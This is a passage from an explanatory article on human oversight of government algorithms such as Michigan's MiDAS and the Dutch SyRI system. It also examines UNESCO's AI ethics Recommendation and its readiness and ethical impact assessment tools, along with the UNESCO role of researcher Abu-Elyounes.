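The first group is the easiest to evade, because an agency can have an employee approve whatever the computer produces. The other two face a harder problem, because people are bad at knowing when to overrule an algorithm. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and training reduces automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, but doesn't eliminate it. Staff at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania did override many of their tool's errors,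 but most of the judges in the bail research by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

Another reason to doubt human oversight is that governments usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their employees, and then ask those employees to check its predictions. This describes MiDAS poorly, since a clerk did not need forecasting skill to see that a claimant had lost a job in week six. Green would answer that an algorithm that needs so many corrections should be improved or abandoned.

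His second objection is about blame. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief faulted sloppy investigators, and the suppliers faulted the people using their product. The leaders who had bought the system could blame the human in the loop.

Green therefore wants institutions to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would first ask whether the use violates fundamental rights. If it does, no amount of oversight makes it acceptable. The agency would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm deserves little trust, people should decide alone. If people and the algorithm both have a role, the agency would test them together, first with laypeople and then with the staff who would use the tool, and keep monitoring after launch. Before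 launch, it would also publish its justification and wait for approval by the public or a democratic body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval for surveillance technology.

Abu-Elyounes's article answers part of this criticism. She rejected token human involvement, asked what the human's role should be, and blamed design and politics as well as the lack of human agency. Her op-ed also held those who adopt and build algorithms responsible, which answers much of the worry about scapegoats. She and Green differ mainly on whether to keep the systems. She proposed a smaller role for MiDAS and more supervision of the Dutch system. By Green's test, the agency should never have started using MiDAS, because judging intent takes discretion and the software did not deserve trust. Her abstract doesn't mention testing whether employees can catch errors or holding a public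 vote. Green has the better argument on MiDAS, since the agency had no good evidence that any division of labour would work.

### Fraud detection since then

Later scholars have taken up her question about the human's role. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn against carelessly adding a person to an automated process and set out the roles regulators might choose from. The law has been slow to follow, and Ljungholm (2026), who uses SyRI as a main example, still asks for a clear definition of "meaningful human oversight" and for supervisory authorities with the resources to conduct real technical audits.

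Gilman would keep humans involved but add other safeguards, including testing before launch, mandatory data reporting and a say for the people affected. Basic information is often missing. When somebody requested records on a commercial fraud-detection system in Washington, D.C., the city's human services department had no documents on tests of the system's accuracy.

Public review can fail too. The University of Michigan (2024) lists Arkansas among several states that have had similar trouble with automated benefits. The state replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm that set disabled people's hours of home care. The people who sued had lost an average of 43% of their hours. In 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that officials had not given the public proper notice and a chance to comment. The state reissued the same algorithm under an emergency rule, and in 2019 the court upheld it.

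Michigan's experience shows the limits of requiring human review through a settlement. In 2017 the state agreed to have a person examine every fraud allegation, but claimants have since gone back to court, arguing that it broke that promise. Fraud has also changed. During the pandemic, criminals stole an estimated $100 billion to $135 billion in US unemployment benefits, often using stolen identities and automated claims. Agencies need software to find fraud on that scale, but detecting organised identity theft requires different checks from detecting a discrepancy in one claimant's weekly earnings.

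## What does her work at UNESCO involve?

Abu-Elyounes's job at UNESCO depends on persuading and helping governments because UNESCO, unlike the court that ended SyRI, cannot force them to change their algorithms. The Berkman Klein Center says only that, as a programme specialist, she leads the Recommendation's implementation "among different stakeholders". In UNESCO's own tools, the stakeholders include ministries, companies, academics and civil society groups.

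Few public documents name her in this role. *Evaluation of the Knowledge Products of the Social and Human Sciences Sector* (Breard, 2023) lists her as a programme specialist for bioethics and the ethics of science and technology, so she was at UNESCO by March 2023. She was one of six staff members in a group that checked the quality of the evaluation, which an independent consultant wrote.

ITU's *WSIS Action Line C10* (2022) does not list her among the speakers at a UNESCO session on putting the Recommendation into practice. Her name is also missing from UNESCO's *Capacity Building for Competent Authorities on AI* (2025), the programme of an expert roundtable. Staff often prepare such events without speaking at them, so these omissions are weak evidence about how much she did. More recently, UNESCO named another official, Lihui Xu, as the contact for the Recommendation in a submission to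 a UN commission on science and technology. Xu may share the work with her or have taken it over, but a contact person is not necessarily in charge.

She has no known public statement on generative AI, AI safety or catastrophic risk.

### What the member states adopted

In November 2019, UNESCO's member states asked for an international standard on the ethics of AI, and two years later adopted the Recommendation. They apply it "on a voluntary basis", through laws or other measures that fit their own constitutions. Someone harmed by a government's algorithm can't win a case just by showing that the government ignored the Recommendation, unless the country has put the same rule into its own law.

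UNESCO avoids a single definition of AI in its Recommendation because any definition would go out of date. The Recommendation covers systems that process data in a way that "resembles intelligent behaviour", which typically includes prediction. That probably includes regression-based bail tools as well as machine learning. MiDAS is a harder case because it applied crude rules, and the Recommendation also mentions a capacity to learn. A government could argue that the Recommendation doesn't cover a simple automated system.

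The Recommendation has four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. The principles on fairness, oversight and explanation are closest to her research. Others cover safety, privacy and sustainability.

Under the Recommendation, everyone who builds or uses AI should make "all reasonable efforts" to avoid discriminatory results, and the people affected should have an effective remedy. The text doesn't choose among the statistical measures in *Contextual Fairness*. It calls for a "contextual assessment" when principles conflict, which resembles her argument for choosing fairness measures by domain. She probably joined UNESCO after the text was drafted, so the resemblance isn't evidence that she influenced it. The Recommendation's concept of fairness also covers matters that error rates can't measure, such as whether rural areas and poorer countries have access to AI.

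On oversight, states should make sure they can always hold a person or an organisation responsible for an AI system. A human should make the final decision when the effects are hard to reverse or lives are at stake. Nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Oversight also includes "inclusive public oversight", which is closer to Green's demand for democratic approval than to a clerk checking results.

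The principle on explanation would have made the most difference to Russell, the Michigan claimant. Under it, people should know when an algorithm has informed a decision about them and be able to get the reasons. They should also be able to put their case to a named member of staff who can correct the decision. But this review comes after the decision. An agency can pay back a tax refund it wrongly seized, so it could claim that the harm is reversible and that no human has to decide first.

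### Assessing a country

UNESCO launched two tools for applying the Recommendation on 13 December 2022, at its first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Prague. The Readiness Assessment Methodology examines a whole country. UNESCO's staff drafted it with advice from more than twenty outside experts, and it covers five dimensions:

| Dimension | Example of what the assessors record |
|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Whether the national AI strategy has a budget |
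| Social and cultural | Public engagement and trust |
| Scientific and educational | AI-related doctorates per head |
| Economic | Share of job adverts that require AI skills |
| Technical and infrastructural | Share of people with access to electricity |

A general question at the start is whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in public services. This question applies directly to bail and welfare.

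UNESCO sets out a work plan of seven steps, which each country can adapt:

1. UNESCO selects a country after consulting its field offices, or the government asks to take part.
2. UNESCO seeks the support of senior politicians and sets up a national team of officials, academics, and people from business and civil society.
3. A local consultant or research organisation coordinates the team and combines its findings.
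4. At a launch event, UNESCO trains the team and agrees a plan with it.
5. A workshop halfway through deals with missing information. Senior officials may have to help the team get it.
6. The team presents a draft report to a wider group and learns about the second tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment.
7. UNESCO publishes the report with a roadmap of the institutions the country needs to build or strengthen.

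The country can repeat the exercise later to track its progress. UNESCO says it does not want to rank countries, although it expects them to compare themselves on particular topics.

The assessors often have to record whether anyone has evaluated a law or policy, as well as whether it exists, which is a strength. The main weakness is that the assessment depends on government. Officials sit on the national team and control much of the information, and the plan needs political support from the start. The Dutch tax authorities hid information about their childcare system from parliament, so they were unlikely to have volunteered it to a consultant.

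### What Egypt got from its assessment

Egypt already had substantial measures for governing AI and data while its assessment was under way. IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2025* (2025) describes a mix of binding and voluntary rules: a data protection law, planned AI legislation, a 2023 charter for responsible AI, and a Responsible AI Center to coordinate ethical practice across sectors.

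Mohamed Farahat, a lawyer, was the lead expert for Egypt's readiness report and belongs to a UNESCO network of AI ethics experts who help countries with this kind of work. In a separate paper, *Towards responsible use of artificial intelligence in science and research*, Farahat (2026) judges that Egypt's strategies and achievements show it is ready to use AI in science. He thinks it still needs comprehensive frameworks for AI governance, data protection and ethics. He also wants a guideline for researchers, with a section on neurotechnology, meaning devices that read or alter brain activity.

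Egypt already has a data protection law, so his call for a data protection framework most likely means he considers the law insufficient for AI, perhaps because a law also needs regulators and detailed rules. A readiness assessment should find this kind of gap, which a simple list of laws would miss, though Egypt's government is not obliged to close it.

### Assessing a single system

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is a long questionnaire for assessing one AI system at a time. UNESCO designed it mainly for officials who buy AI for governments, though developers can use it too. A city might use it, for example, when buying software that picks out suspicious benefit claims.

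The city first describes the system, its purpose and its users, and states whether people can challenge or reverse its output. It then has to justify using AI at all and explain whether it considered a simpler method or one without an algorithm. It checks that no one could use the software for social scoring or mass surveillance. It also names the person who makes the final decision and plans how to consult the people affected, with attention to those who have the least power over the project.

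The city then answers seven sets of questions about the Recommendation's principles, listing the benefits and harms it expects for each set. It rates each harm by gravity, from "moderate/minor" to "catastrophic", and by how many people it affects, how long it lasts, how easily the city could repair it and how likely it is. UNESCO gives economic loss as an example of harm with "low" remediability, meaning that people recover only with serious difficulty. A wrongful fraud penalty would fit that description. The city must also state which extreme cases would make it stop the system immediately.

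The ratings do not produce a pass-or-fail score, and UNESCO admits that they involve the "arbitrary judgement of project teams". The city should begin the assessment at the design stage and return to it during the purchase and at regular intervals after launch. UNESCO encourages governments to publish the result.

This document cites Abu-Elyounes's research. One of its questions is which technical notion of fairness the system follows, such as individual fairness or equal opportunity, and a footnote refers officials to a 2019 version of *Contextual Fairness* for a list. The citation shows that UNESCO found her article useful, but not that she wrote the question. The document does not credit her as an author.

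The question also leaves out the main point of her article, because officials have to name a measure of fairness but not explain why it suits the domain. Another question, about differences in accuracy between groups, would reveal the gap in accuracy in the invented bail tool described earlier, which is right about 60% of defendants in the first group and 84% in the second. But the supplier could then name a measure that the tool satisfies, and would not have to justify that choice in answering any of the fairness questions.

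The questions on human oversight have a similar gap. Officials must state whether a decision gets "meaningful human oversight" before it takes effect, who can override the system and whether staff might rely on it too much. UNESCO warns that badly designed oversight can add bias, and cites a study that Green co-wrote. Yet none of the oversight questions requires evidence that reviewers catch errors, which Green considers essential. A city could describe the kind of well-defined staff role that Abu-Elyounes recommended without knowing whether staff perform it well.

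Another difficulty is who fills in the form. A city buying a system it has not yet seen can answer the early questions, but UNESCO suggests sending most of the rest to potential suppliers or leaving them until the city has chosen one. Suppliers know their products best, but they also have the most reason to make them look safe. The assessment includes questions about independent audits and access to the code, so a determined buyer could use it to demand proof, though a buyer without technical staff might have to take the supplier's word.

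### Supervising AI in Europe

Questionnaires are of limited use unless an authority can check the answers. On 5 October 2023, UNESCO, the European Commission and the Dutch regulator for digital infrastructure launched a project called Supervising AI by Competent Authorities. Competent authorities are the national bodies that enforce the AI Act, the EU's AI law. The Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure's *Designing Institutional Frameworks for the Ethical Governance of AI in the Netherlands* (2023) describes each partner's role. UNESCO would survey how countries in Europe and beyond supervise AI, write case studies, collect good practices and train officials. The Dutch authority would put UNESCO in touch with regulators in other EU countries and comment on drafts. The Commission would pay for the project through a technical support fund.

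The announcement doesn't name Abu-Elyounes, and no other source connects her with the project. She would have been an obvious person to consult, because she had written about two Dutch algorithm scandals.

Regulators and researchers met at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris for the roundtable on 28 May 2025. They discussed how to organise supervisory authorities of different sizes, how data protection and market regulators can share information, and regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a new system under a regulator's supervision. Dafna Feinholz chaired the opening session. She headed the section in which Breard lists Abu-Elyounes. UNESCO planned to use the conclusions in the project's final reports.

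This project differs from most of UNESCO's work on the Recommendation because Dutch regulators can use UNESCO's advice to enforce a binding law, the AI Act. Regulators in countries without such a law may have nothing to enforce.

UNESCO also brings governments together at its Global Forum, which met in Riyadh in September 2026. Shortly before the forum opened, UNESCO's Director-General, Khaled El Enany, called for combined global efforts on AI governance, according to QNA's *UNESCO Chief Says AI Governance Requires Combined Global Efforts*. It is unknown whether Abu-Elyounes took part in the forum.

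### The limits of a voluntary standard

The main criticism of the Recommendation is that it works only where governments want it to. A state can vote for it, carry out a readiness assessment and go on using a harmful algorithm without penalty.

The Recommendation is supposed to lead to national laws that courts can enforce. In the foreword to the readiness methodology, Gabriela Ramos, then head of UNESCO's social and human sciences sector, called self-regulation insufficient and argued for capable governments that protect the rule of law online. According to Digital Watch's *WSIS Action Line C10*, a panel at a UNESCO-related session gave another reason to start with ethics: ethical principles are broader than laws and easier to adapt, while laws turn them into specific duties.

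There is evidence that governments use the tools. In October 2023, UNESCO was helping more than fifty countries apply the Recommendation. A former negotiator for the G20 group of large economies later wrote in a Mail & Guardian opinion piece that the Recommendation guides the national strategies of more than seventy countries. Tanzania was due to launch its readiness report on 29 May 2025, according to the African IGF (2025), a regional meeting on internet governance. None of this shows how many agencies changed or abandoned an algorithm as a result.

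Abu-Elyounes helped to check Breard's evaluation of 101 publications and other products that her sector completed between 2018 and 2021, before UNESCO launched the two tools. Policymakers more often thought these products had enriched international debate than changed national policy. When national policy did change, other work in the country had often helped. This supports UNESCO's decision to send experts and train officials as well as publish guidance.

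Such help is most useful to a government that wants to control its algorithms but doesn't know how. It would have helped less in Michigan, where the agency made money from false accusations.
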